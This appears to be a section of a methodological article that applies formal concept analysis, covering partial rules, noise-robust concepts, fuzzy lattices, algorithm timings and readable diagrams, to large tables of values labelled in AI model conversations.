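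Researchers are still working out which conclusions follow from approximate rules. Balcázar (2010), in *Redundancy, Deduction Schemes, and Minimum-Size Bases for Association Rules*, gives complete methods for deciding when one partial rule makes another redundant, but fully solves the problem for several rules acting together only when there are two. Fröhlich, Häggblom and colleagues (2026), in *Approximate Functional Dependencies*, study a related kind of database rule, which has to hold only after a stated share of the rows is ignored. They found a valid consequence that a set of inference rules published in 2017 had missed.

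The number of partial rules also varies widely. *Discovering Implicational Knowledge in Wikidata* (2019) reports that 99.9% of items with an orbital period and a farthest orbital point also have a nearest point. This rule is worth keeping, but the canonical basis omits it because of the few exceptions. Luxenburger's bases include such partial rules, but for two versions of a Wikidata dataset they contained 359,745 and 293,038 rules. Hirth and Hanika, by contrast, found no rules about research topics for the NeurIPS conference when they required a support of 3% and a confidence of 50%.

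Borchmann puts the partial rules to an expert. In ordinary attribute exploration, the expert never sees a rule that already has an exception in the table. In his version, the expert reviews any rule above the threshold, and the rule is dropped only if the expert supplies a counterexample. If 95 of 100 cautious replies have a cross for honesty, the analyst can read the other five. This is probably the best use of a threshold for value labels, since reading the exceptions can distinguish a missed label from a dishonest warning. The method requires more questions, and the version that minimises the number of accepted rules may be too slow in practice.

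### Rules that fill in labels

Accepted rules could also be used to complete the table. If caution implies honesty, a labeller who has marked caution need not be asked about honesty. In *How Much Does One Wrong Answer Cost?*, Gui and Shen (2026) analyse this way of asking a language model fewer questions. Their procedure goes through the questions in some order, skips any whose answer follows from earlier answers, and never revisits an answer.

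Suppose a reply shows neither honesty nor caution, and the labeller would wrongly answer "yes" to caution. If the caution question comes first, the reply gets two false crosses, because caution implies honesty. If the honesty question comes first, the correct "no" also rules out caution, so the labeller never gets to make the mistake. Random order therefore averages one wrong cell, the same as without skipping. Gui and Shen prove that this equality holds for all rules with a single premise, as long as errors are independent and rare.

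Rules with two premises can upset it. Suppose honesty is a premise of $k$ rules like "honesty and warmth imply autonomy", and a reply has every other premise but neither honesty nor any of the conclusions. A false "yes" to honesty then costs on average

$$(k+1)\int_0^1 (1-u^2)^k\,du$$

wrong cells. That is 1.3 for one rule, 3.0 for ten and 8.9 for a hundred.

The same issue arises when a model merges near-synonyms in a list of values. Suppose ten labels all mean the same thing. Comparing one label with each of the other nine is enough to group all ten if every answer is "same". Gui and Shen show that this method gives 1.8 times the expected number of wrong pairs that comparing all 45 pairs would. Comparing each label with the next in a chain gives 3.7 times the number, because one wrong answer in the middle separates five labels from the other five.

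The bigger objection for a value lattice is circularity. A table filled in using the rule "caution implies honesty" can't contain an exception to that rule, so it can't be evidence for it.

### Stability under noise

Stability, described earlier, is also a popular filter for noise, because it equals the probability that a concept's intent stays the same if a coin toss decides whether to delete each reply. The concept of honesty alone covers more replies than the concept of honesty and autonomy, but is less stable (6/16 compared with 5/8). Only one honest reply, r1, doesn't respect autonomy, so deleting it removes the concept of honesty alone.

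Deleting half of the replies is a severe test. *On interestingness measures of formal concepts* (Kuznetsov and Makhalova, 2016) shows that stability is a special case of *robustness*, which lets the analyst choose the probability of deletion. If each reply has a 10% chance of being deleted, the concept of honesty and autonomy survives with probability 0.98 and the concept of honesty with probability 0.89.

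In the damaged table, stability partly identifies the error. The missing cross created two false concepts. One, caution alone, has a stability of 1/4, the lowest of the eleven concepts. The other, caution with autonomy, has a stability of 1/2, the same as five genuine concepts. The error also removed the concept of honesty, caution and autonomy, which no ranking of the remaining concepts can restore.

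Kuznetsov and Makhalova tested such rankings on five tables. Four had simple, known lattices, with 300 or 400 objects and four to six attributes. The fifth was part of a mushroom dataset, with 500 objects and 14 attributes. They flipped cells at random and measured how well each index ranked the original concepts above those created by noise. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect separation.

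Robustness gave the most consistent results. Estimates of stability that take little compute scored above 0.7, though they got worse as the noise increased. Some other indices did better on particular tables but varied a lot, with one ranging from 0.67 to 0.95. In general, the structure of the lattice mattered more than the amount of noise. Someone studying values doesn't know the true structure, so these scores are only a rough guide.

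The studies differ on one alternative, *separation*, which compares the crosses inside a concept with all the crosses in its rows and columns. Kuznetsov and Makhalova include it among the most suitable indices for noisy data, but *On mining complex sequential data by means of FCA and pattern structures* (2015) describes it as less reliable for such data. Separation performs unevenly across Kuznetsov and Makhalova's tables, which may explain the difference.

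Stability has a more basic weakness for value labels. *Detecting Important Patterns Using Conceptual Relevance Interestingness Measure* (2021) describes stability in terms of deleting "noisy objects", but a labeller usually gets single cells wrong, not whole replies. Suppose 1,000 cautious replies are all honest and the labeller misses honesty in 50 of them. The false concept "caution alone" disappears only if random deletion removes all 50. Its stability is therefore about $1 - 2^{-50}$, almost the maximum of 1, even though it comes entirely from labelling errors.

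The logarithmic scale $-\log_2(1 - \text{stability})$ makes stability values in large tables easier to compare. The false concept scores about 50 on this scale, and it would score about 500 if honesty were genuinely absent from half of the cautious replies. Ranking concepts by stability is therefore still informative, but a fixed stability cut-off such as 0.9 is useless in a large table.

Computing stability exactly can take longer than building the lattice. *Detecting Local Community Structures in Social Networks Using Concept Interestingness* (2019) estimates it from $s$ evenly spread subsets, with an error that shrinks roughly in proportion to $(\log s)/s$. For most purposes, a few thousand subsets should be enough.

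### Concepts with some empty cells

A *fault-tolerant concept* is a block of crosses that may have a few gaps. *Constraint-based mining of fault-tolerant patterns from Boolean data* (Besson, Pensa and colleagues, 2005) compares three definitions. The strictest allows at most $\delta$ gaps in each row and each column of the block. It also requires every row outside the block to have at least $\varepsilon$ more gaps in the block's columns than any row inside it, and the same applies to columns. With $\delta = 0$ and $\varepsilon = 1$, this definition gives ordinary formal concepts.

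The ten replies with five missed crosses have at most one gap in each row and each column. Setting $\delta = 1$ therefore recovers the whole block instead of the 32 fragments, provided other replies express few of the five values.

The six replies are a harder case. The analyst wants to recover the block of r1 and r2 with honesty and caution, which now has one gap. But r3 is honest and not cautious, so it also has one gap in those two columns. It therefore fits as well as r2, and the block fails the second condition. A looser definition starts from caution and adds every value that at most one cautious reply lacks. This restores honesty but also adds autonomy, because it treats r1's real lack of autonomy the same as r2's missing cross for honesty. Tolerating one gap per value can erase any real distinction that depends on one reply.

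Besson and colleagues tested the definitions on a table of 30 objects and 15 attributes containing three separate blocks, each of ten objects by five attributes. They made 40 noisy copies, changing between 1% and 40% of the cells. Fault-tolerant concepts generally did better than ordinary ones. Below 5% noise, the strictest definition, with $\delta = 3$ and $\varepsilon$ of 2 or 3, recovered exactly the three original blocks. Besson and colleagues recommend this definition up to about 15% noise, beyond which the other two did slightly better.

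Value lattices probably tolerate less noise than these results suggest. The blocks shared no rows or columns, whereas the honest and warm replies overlap in r6. Besson and colleagues also report the settings that came closest to the known answer for each definition, but an analyst of a real model has no known answer to guide the choice of settings.

They then analysed hospital records for 329 children with meningitis, described by 60 yes/no properties, and kept only blocks with at least ten patients and five properties. In the table below, "one-sided" blocks have a limit on gaps in each property's column but not in each patient's row.

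| Type of block | Setting | Blocks found | Time in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal concepts | no gaps | 354,366 | 5 |
| One-sided | 1 gap per property | 141,983 | 19 |
| One-sided | 6 gaps per property | 13,382 | 2 |
| Strictest definition | $\delta = 1$, $\varepsilon = 2$ | 75,378 | 1,507 |
| Strictest definition | $\delta = 1$, $\varepsilon = 6$ | 2,021 | 140 |

With $\varepsilon = 1$, the computation under the strictest definition was too slow to finish. Computers are much faster now, but a table of value labels could have a thousand times as many rows.

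Besson and colleagues used medical knowledge to check the content of the blocks. They looked for blocks that included "bacteria detected" with at least one exception, expecting these to describe bacterial rather than viral cases. The strictest definition with $\varepsilon = 2$ gave 24 such blocks, and only one seemed irrelevant. With $\varepsilon = 3$ it gave a single block, with 14 patients, all of whom had bacterial meningitis, and 11 compatible properties. One-sided blocks with five gaps per property no longer made sense, because some combined the presence of bacteria with their absence. An analyst could run a similar check on values by including pairs of labels that nobody would apply to the same reply, then reducing the tolerance until no block contains both labels of a pair.

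### Graded labels

The missing cross in r2 might come from a cut-off. Perhaps the labeller gave r2's honesty a score of 0.4, and the analyst counted only scores of at least 0.5. A *fuzzy concept lattice* keeps the scores, so a reply can belong to a concept to some degree. *Attribute Dependencies for Data with Grades* (2014) sets out the logic behind rules for such tables. It needs an operation $a \to b$ that gives the truth of "if $a$ then $b$" when $a$ and $b$ are degrees between 0 and 1. A common choice, named after the logician Jan Łukasiewicz, is

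$$a \to b = \min(1,\ 1 - a + b).$$

In the rule "caution implies honesty", $a$ is a reply's score for caution and $b$ is its score for honesty. The rule's truth in the table is its lowest value over all replies.

| Reply | Caution | Honesty | Truth of the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| r1 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1 |
| r2 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

If the other four replies score 0 for caution, the rule is true to degree 0.5. With crosses instead of scores, it would be false. A near miss therefore does less damage than before, but a confident mistake is still serious. If the labeller had scored r2's honesty at 0.05, the rule would be true only to degree 0.15.

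Taking the lowest value also means that good replies never outweigh a bad one. If each of 100 cautious replies has a 5% chance of a very low honesty score, the chance that the rule is undamaged is again 0.006. Fuzzy lattices reduce the harm done by borderline scores but do little about frequent errors.

*On minimal sets of graded attribute implications* (2014) describes an option that could help when the premise is doubtful. The rule becomes "if it is very true that the reply is cautious, then it is honest". In the strictest version, only a caution score of 1 counts as very true, so r2, at 0.9, no longer counts against the rule. But r1 no longer counts for it either, which lowers the rule's support.

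The lattice can also become much larger. Four values allow 16 possible intents if each is yes or no, 81 if each has three grades, and 14,641 if each has eleven grades, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. *Exploring noisy contexts with probabilistic formal concepts* (Vityaev and Martinovich, 2017) generalises formal concepts with probabilities instead of degrees of truth.

### Errors that repeat

Kuznetsov and Makhalova flipped cells at random, Besson and colleagues added uniform noise, and Gui and Shen assumed independent errors. A labeller's bias is systematic, and all four remedies preserve it. If a labeller marks honesty whenever it marks caution, the false rule that caution implies honesty has a confidence of 1, and its concepts can be stable and have no gaps. The rule also holds fully in a fuzzy lattice if the honesty score is never below the caution score.

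Taking a majority vote over several labels for each reply corrects most random errors, but not errors that the labeller repeats. If a labeller misses honesty 5% of the time and its mistakes are independent, a majority vote of five labels misses it only 0.12% of the time. An exact rule with a support of 100 then survives with probability 0.89 instead of 0.006. If half of the misses instead recur every time because the labeller doesn't recognise a certain kind of honesty, the vote removes almost all of the other half, but the rule survives with a probability of only about 0.08. Finding these repeated errors requires a different labeller, because repeated labels from one model reveal only its random errors.

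### Confidence scores and repeated samples

The best treatment of a score depends on what it means. A warmth score of 0.5 might mean that the reply is mildly warm, and a fuzzy lattice suits this case because it preserves the difference between mild and strong warmth. It might instead mean that the labeller is 50% sure the reply is warm. Fuzzy logic calculates the degree of a combination from the degrees of its parts, but the probability of a combination also depends on how the parts are related. Two values that are each 50% likely could occur together half the time or never.

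For scores of the second kind, partial rules are the better choice. The analyst can replace counts with expected counts, so that the confidence of "caution implies honesty" is approximately

$$\frac{\sum_g p_g(\text{caution})\, p_g(\text{honesty})}{\sum_g p_g(\text{caution})},$$

where $p_g$ is the labeller's probability for reply $g$. If the scores for r1 and r2 in the last table are probabilities, this gives 1.08/1.70, or 0.64. The formula assumes that the labeller's doubts about the two values are independent. It also needs scores that match reality, so the analyst should check by hand that about 80% of the labels with a score of 0.8 are correct.

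Repeated samples of the same prompt vary in a different way, because the replies themselves differ. Xiong and Staab combined several prompts by taking the average or highest probability, and an analyst could do the same with several replies. But taking the highest score would accumulate errors. If the labeller wrongly adds a value to 2% of replies, at least one of ten replies would have the false label 18% of the time. Pooling can also create combinations of values that no single reply has. If five replies to a prompt are only honest and the other five only warm, the pooled row has both values.

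It's better to keep each reply as a row but compute stability by deleting whole prompts instead of single replies. Suppose the only 20 cautious replies without honesty all come from one prompt that the labeller misunderstood. Deleting each reply with probability ½ gives the concept of caution alone a stability of about 0.999999. Deleting each prompt with probability ½ gives about 0.5, which correctly reflects the concept's dependence on a single prompt. Partial rules need the same precaution, because 20 replies to one prompt provide much less evidence than one reply to each of 20 prompts.

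## How large a table can be analysed and read?

The table of six invented replies has ten concepts, few enough to check by hand. Anthropic's 2026 table has 309,815 conversations and 339 values. At that size, it matters how many concepts there are, how long a computer takes to find them, and how many a person can take in. There are usually too many concepts to read long before they take too long to compute.

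### The number of concepts

An intent determines its extent and vice versa, so a table can't have more concepts than its shorter side has subsets:

$$\text{number of concepts} \le 2^{\min(|G|,\,|M|)}.$$

For 339 values the limit is about $10^{102}$. A table reaches the limit if it has as many rows as columns and each row lacks a different attribute. *LinCbO* (Janostik, Konecny and Krajča, 2020) tested one with 18 rows and 18 columns, which has $2^{18}$ = 262,144 concepts. *Maximal Biclique Enumeration with Improved Worst-Case Time Complexity Guarantee* (Wang, Yu and Long, 2026) describes the same worst case as a network that links rows to columns. Its formula gives two fewer concepts because it excludes the one with no rows and the one with no columns.

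Value labels don't fit this pattern, since no conversation expresses 338 of the 339 values. Any intent that occurs in a conversation is a subset of that conversation's row, and a row with $k$ crosses has $2^k$ subsets. If every conversation had four values, the table could have at most about 5 million concepts. With ten values each, the limit would be 317 million, and with 20 it would be 325 billion.

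The average of four values per conversation that Huang and colleagues found may be too low here, because a labeller who has to consider all 339 values will probably mark more. A few conversations can also have far more values than the average, and a set of just 30 values has about a billion subsets.

The number of concepts depends more on how the crosses are arranged than on the size of the table. When Vemuri and colleagues built lattices from image classes, a table with 50 classes and 85 attributes produced 64,315 concepts, while one with 100 classes and 700 attributes produced only 915.

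There is no known shortcut, in general, for finding the exact number of concepts. *A New Algorithm based on Extent Bit-array for Computing Formal Concepts* (2021) notes that the problem is #P-complete, which means it is among the hardest in a very large class of counting problems. In practice, analysts use a program to enumerate and count the concepts.

### The number of rules

The canonical basis can be enormous too. Suppose a list of values contains professionalism and $n$ pairs of near-synonyms, such as honesty and candour or caution and prudence. Suppose also that the labeller marks professionalism whenever a reply has at least one value from every pair. The premise of an implication can't contain "or", so the basis needs a separate rule for each way of choosing one value from every pair, which makes $2^n$ rules. A specially built table with $3n$ rows can produce them all. With 20 pairs,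 that table has 60 rows and 41 values, and it gives 1,048,576 rules, none of them redundant. Merging each pair into one value would leave a single rule.

In a sparse table of value labels, a large part of the basis may consist of rules about combinations that never occur. If two values never occur together and neither implies anything alone, the basis includes a rule that the pair implies every other value, even though no conversation supports it.

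In tests by Janostik and colleagues, the number of rules was only loosely related to the number of concepts. The times are for their own algorithm, which computes the basis.

| Table | Rows × columns | Crosses per row | Concepts | Basis rules | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random crosses | 900 × 100 | 4 | 2,472 | 7,994 | 0.2 seconds |
| Each row lacks one attribute | 18 × 18 | 17 | 262,144 | 0 | 0.1 seconds |
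| Telescope readings | 19,020 × 202 | 11 | 1,376,212 | 654,028 | 74 minutes |
| Shuttle data | 43,500 × 178 | 82 | 38,199,148 | 936 | 4.4 hours |

The researchers divided the numerical telescope readings into intervals. Using 20 intervals per measurement instead of 10 raised the number of rules from 154,090 to 654,028. Finer value labels could also increase the number of rules, which is one reason to prefer the list of 339 values to the list of 3,307.

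### NextClosure on the six replies

*NextClosure*, an algorithm by Bernhard Ganter, finds every intent exactly once. It treats each set of values as a binary number and lists the intents in increasing order. If the values are ordered honesty, caution, autonomy, warmth, the set {honesty, autonomy} is 1010.

To get from one intent to the next, the algorithm goes through the values from right to left. If the current set contains the value, it removes the value and moves on. If not, it adds the value and computes the closure. It accepts the closure unless the closure contains a new value to the left of the one just added, in which case it drops the closure and tries the next value. The run on the six replies starts with the closure of the empty set, which is empty because the replies have no value in common.

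| Current intent | Value added | Closure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| none (0000) | warmth | warmth | accept 0001 |
| warmth | autonomy | autonomy | accept 0010 |
| autonomy | warmth | autonomy, warmth | accept 0011 |
| autonomy, warmth | caution | honesty, caution | reject: brings in honesty |
| autonomy, warmth | honesty | honesty | accept 1000 |
| honesty | warmth | honesty, autonomy, warmth | reject: brings in autonomy |
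| honesty | autonomy | honesty, autonomy | accept 1010 |

The rejected sets appear again at their proper places, 1100 and 1011. Each rejection comes from one of the two rules in the canonical basis. The full run computes 13 closures to find the ten intents, and it needs to store only the current intent.

### Measured times

NextClosure is easy to follow but slow on large tables, because it computes each closure from scratch. The related algorithm *Close-by-One* keeps the extent of the current concept and intersects it with one more column at each step. Janostik and colleagues reproduce these timings from earlier work by Outrata and Vychodil.

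| Table | Rows × columns | Crosses per row | Concepts | NextClosure | Close-by-One |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mushrooms | 8,124 × 119 | 23 | 238,710 | 54 s | 0.5 s |
| Web visits | 32,711 × 296 | 3 | 129,009 | 243 s | 0.2 s |
| Census records | 48,842 × 104 | 9 | 180,115 | 135 s | 0.3 s |
| Internet advertisements | 3,279 × 1,557 | 14 | 9,192 | 114 s | 0.3 s |

The web-visit table is the closest match to a table of value labels, with nearly as many columns as Anthropic's and about three crosses per row. Close-by-One was a thousand times faster on it. The same technique doesn't speed up computing the canonical basis, so that takes much longer.

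These running times are far shorter than the theoretical guarantees suggest. Ignatov states that the running time of Close-by-One grows at most in proportion to $|G|^2\,|M|\,|L|$, where $|L|$ is the number of concepts. On the web data, the algorithm took about two millionths of a second per concept.

*Counting Maximal Bicliques in Large Sparse Bipartite Graphs by Degeneracy-Anchored Enumeration* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger count, the current record of 19.6 billion concepts in just over an hour, or about 5 million per second. The search takes at most $n \cdot 2^d$ steps, where $n$ is the total number of rows and columns, and $d$ is the largest number for which some part of the table has at least $d$ crosses in each of its rows and columns. This $d$ can't exceed the number of crosses in the fullest row, and it is often much smaller.

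At 5 million concepts per second, 317 million concepts would take about a minute and 325 billion would take about 18 hours. But Chen, Liu and colleagues report that real networks with a few million links can have up to $10^{14}$ concepts, which would take more than seven months.

Storing the concepts is harder than counting them. Vemuri and colleagues' lattice of 64,315 concepts, with its lines, took 64 megabytes, or about a kilobyte per concept. At that rate, 5 million concepts would need 5 gigabytes. *Formal Concept Analysis and Homotopical Combinatorics* (2025) describes a modified parallel Close-by-One program that counts concepts without printing each one and fixes a counter that could overflow beyond about 2.1 billion concepts. An analyst should count the concepts this way before deciding whether to build the whole lattice.

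### Iceberg lattices

An *iceberg lattice* keeps only the concepts whose extent reaches a minimum size. For the six replies, setting the minimum at three keeps points 1, 2, 3, 4 and 6. Caution occurs in only two replies, so it disappears, along with the rule that caution implies honesty.

For Anthropic's table, a threshold of 1% means about 3,098 conversations. If each conversation has four values, it belongs to at most 16 extents. All the extents together then have at most 16 × 309,815 members, and each concept that survives needs at least 3,098 of them, so no more than 1,600 can survive. In general, with $k_g$ values in conversation $g$ and a threshold $s$,

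$$\text{concepts kept} \le \frac{1}{s\,|G|}\sum_{g \in G} 2^{k_g}.$$

Programs for this are easy to find, because shops have long looked for products that customers often buy together. *LCM from FCA Point of View* (2020) shows that LCM, a well-known program for finding such products, is essentially Close-by-One with speed-ups for sparse data.

However, a 1% threshold also removes many combinations of common values. The ten most common values in Huang and colleagues' study range in frequency from 23.4% (helpfulness) to 5.3% (accuracy). If they occurred independently, 25 of their 45 pairs would reach 1%, but no combination of three would. An iceberg lattice at this threshold would therefore show mainly single values and pairs, plus any larger groups that occur together more often than they would by chance.

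Losing rare values is more serious. A value in 0.5% of conversations occurs about 1,550 times, which is plenty for testing a rule, but the threshold removes it. Some of the values that matter most for safety are probably even rarer. Lowering the threshold for the whole table brings back thousands of uninteresting combinations of common values, so it's better to analyse the rare values separately.

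### Object and attribute concepts

Keeping only the points that carry a name in the line diagram also shrinks the lattice. In *Convergence issues in Relational Concept Analysis based on AOC-posets*, Dolques, Braud and colleagues (2026) call the result an *AOC-poset*, for "attribute-object-concept", and note that it preserves the original information.

In the six-reply lattice, only points 1 and 10 have no name, so the reduced diagram keeps the other eight. Without r3, point 6, which groups the honest replies that respect autonomy, would also have no name. The full lattice would still show this group, but the reduced diagram would omit it. Replies r2 and r6 would each lie below both honesty and autonomy, but no single point would show that they share the two values.

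This kind of diagram keeps rare values, which is an advantage over icebergs. But it can have as many named points as the table has distinct rows and columns. For Anthropic's table, the 339 value names are manageable, but the conversations could add as many as 309,815 more points. Drawing only the points with value names solves this but loses any rule with two values in its premise. The diagram then contains the same information as a table of one-value implications.

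Dolques and colleagues also found a problem with linked tables. An analyst might have one table for prompts and another for replies, and use groups found in one as attributes in the other. Repeating this always reaches a stable result with full lattices, but may not with the reduced diagrams. They offer a variant of the reduced diagrams that does.

### Boolean factorisation

*Boolean factorisation* looks for a small number of concepts whose blocks of crosses together cover the table. If $A_{gl}$ is 1 when reply $g$ is in the extent of concept $l$, and $B_{lm}$ is 1 when value $m$ is in its intent, the aim is

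$$I_{gm} = \max_{l}\, \min(A_{gl},\, B_{lm}),$$

with as few concepts as possible. A cell has a cross when at least one chosen concept covers it.

The six replies have 13 crosses. Point 5 (honesty and caution), point 6 (honesty and autonomy) and point 4 (warmth) cover 12 of them. Covering the last one, autonomy in r4, requires a fourth concept. An analyst who accepts one missing cross can summarise the replies briefly: some give frank warnings, some are frank and leave the decision to the user, and some are warm.

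This is an attractive summary, but it drops most of the order between concepts, and the choice isn't always unique. With four concepts, point 2 would work as well as point 6. Finding the smallest set is also computationally hard, so programs usually pick the concept that covers the most remaining crosses and repeat. This again favours common values. If each conversation has four values, a value found in 0.04% of conversations accounts for only 0.01% of the crosses, and a summary that covers 95% of the crosses can easily omit it.

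### Rules learned from samples

When the canonical basis is too large to compute, an analyst can learn a *probably approximately correct* basis instead. The error $\varepsilon$ is the highest acceptable chance that the rules and the table give different closures for a randomly drawn set of values. The risk $\delta$ is the chance that the procedure returns a basis whose error is above $\varepsilon$.

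The learner proposes a list of rules, tests it on random sets and revises it whenever a test fails. It stops when a list passes every test. To keep the overall risk below $\delta$, the $i$-th list needs

$$q_i = \left\lceil \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\left(\ln\frac{1}{\delta} + i \ln 2\right)\right\rceil$$

successful tests. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.05$, that is 369 tests for the first list and about 7,200 for the hundredth.

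The guarantee depends on how the analyst draws the random sets. If each of the 339 values has a 50% chance of being included, a typical set has about 170 values. Almost certainly no conversation expresses all of them, so the closure is the full list. The plainly false rule "every conversation expresses every value" would then pass, because it gives the right closure for almost every such set. Picking a random conversation and testing a few of its values would be better. Even then, every rule about a value found in 0.1% of conversations could be wrong without pushing the error above 1%.

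### Diagrams that people can read

Vemuri and colleagues' lattice has 64,315 concepts, with 7,876 on its largest level. At one centimetre per concept, a drawing of the lattice would be almost 79 metres wide.

A larger table can still be readable if its rows have little in common. Bendimerad, Mathonat and colleagues (2024) drew the lattice of 32 data structures at a software company, which together used 190 field names, in *Exploiting Formal Concept Analysis for Data Modeling in Data Lakes*. The lattice was wide but not very tall. The researchers read it from the top to find widespread fields with similar meanings, such as "user" and "username", and from the bottom to find fields that occurred in only one structure. Merging the duplicates left 88 names. The same method could find near-synonyms in a list of values, although people have to judge whether two labels mean the same thing.

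A *nested line diagram* helps with tables that have more structure. The analyst divides the values into two groups, draws one group's lattice with large circles, and draws the other group's lattice inside each circle. For the six replies, one group could be honesty and caution, and the other autonomy and warmth. The first group has three intents and the second has four, so the nested diagram has 12 positions. The numbers below are the points of the original diagram.

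| | no value | autonomy | warmth | autonomy, warmth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **no value** | 1 | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| **honesty** | 2 | 6 | empty | 9 |
| **honesty, caution** | 5 | 8 | empty | 10 |

There is no row for caution alone, because caution implies honesty. The two positions are empty because honesty and warmth together imply autonomy. So rules within a group are visible in that group's own diagram, and rules that connect the groups leave positions empty.

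A *local view* shows only the conversations that express one chosen value. Its lattice is the part of the full lattice at and below that value's point. For warmth, these are points 4, 7, 9 and 10. A local view works well for rare values because the analyst can set a threshold relative to the smaller table. If a value occurs in 310 conversations, a 10% threshold keeps any combination found in at least 31 of them. The view leaves out all other conversations, so it can't show whether autonomy is more common in warm replies than in other replies.

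### Naming the concepts

Points in a diagram also need names, and most software doesn't supply useful ones. Gutierrez, Huchard and colleagues (2026), in *A Variability-Based Framework for Interpretable Naming in Formal and Relational Concept Analysis*, report that some tools give each concept a meaningless identifier and others give it no name at all. They used a language model to suggest names, and varied whether the prompt included the concept's attributes, its objects, its neighbours in the lattice or the implications. On a small set of pizzerias, pizzas and ingredients, the suggested names depended on what the prompt included. The order of naming can also matter if the names of general concepts go into the prompts for specific ones.

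The same would happen with values. A model given only the intent of point 6 might produce the name "respectful candour". If it were also given the replies, and they all happened to be medical, it might produce "informed consent". The second name is more vivid, but it adds a topic that isn't in the intent, and readers might assume that the model being studied is following a principle of medical ethics. Gutierrez and colleagues suggest that differences between names can reveal choices of interpretation and problems in the data. An analyst could generate one name from the intent alone and another from the intent with sample replies, then look closely at any concept whose names differ. The list of values should stay next to the name in either case.

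### A design for 339 values

The analyst should begin by counting the crosses in each row and running a program that counts concepts without storing them. The computation should be manageable if most conversations have four to ten values, but the analyst will probably need a threshold from the start if many have 20 or more. Even a lattice that fits in memory will be far too large to draw, so the rest of the design divides the work.

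| Part of the analysis | Choice | Basis for the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Overview of common values | Iceberg lattice at 1%, one for each model | Judgement; try 0.5% and 2% as well |
| Smallest premise for a rule | 300 conversations | Mostly the figures: a confidence of 0.95 is then uncertain by about 2.5 points either way |
| Length of premises | One or two values | Judgement; longer premises multiply the number of tests |
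| Values below 1% | Local view if there are at least 300 conversations, otherwise reading by hand | The figures for the minimum; judgement for which values to examine |
| Comparison of languages | Only for values in at least 6% of conversations | The figures: each model has about 5,000 conversations per language |
| Diagrams | Eight values, nested as four and four | The figures give at most 256 positions; eight is a judgement |

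Premises of one or two values allow about 19.4 million rules with a single value as the conclusion, far too many to test reliably. The minimum of 300 conversations removes most of them. If each conversation has four values, at most about 6,200 of the 57,291 pairs can occur that often. The minimum is only 0.1% of the whole table, so it keeps many values that the 1% threshold would remove. It is 0.3% of the conversations for a single model and nearly 6% for one model in one language. Only eight values in the 2025 study were that common, so a lattice for each language would have to be very small.

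Before looking at the rules, the analyst should choose which rare values to examine. These should include the values that would be most worrying in a deployed model, such as deception or manipulation, even if they occur fewer than 300 times. With only 40 conversations, no lattice is needed because someone can read them all.
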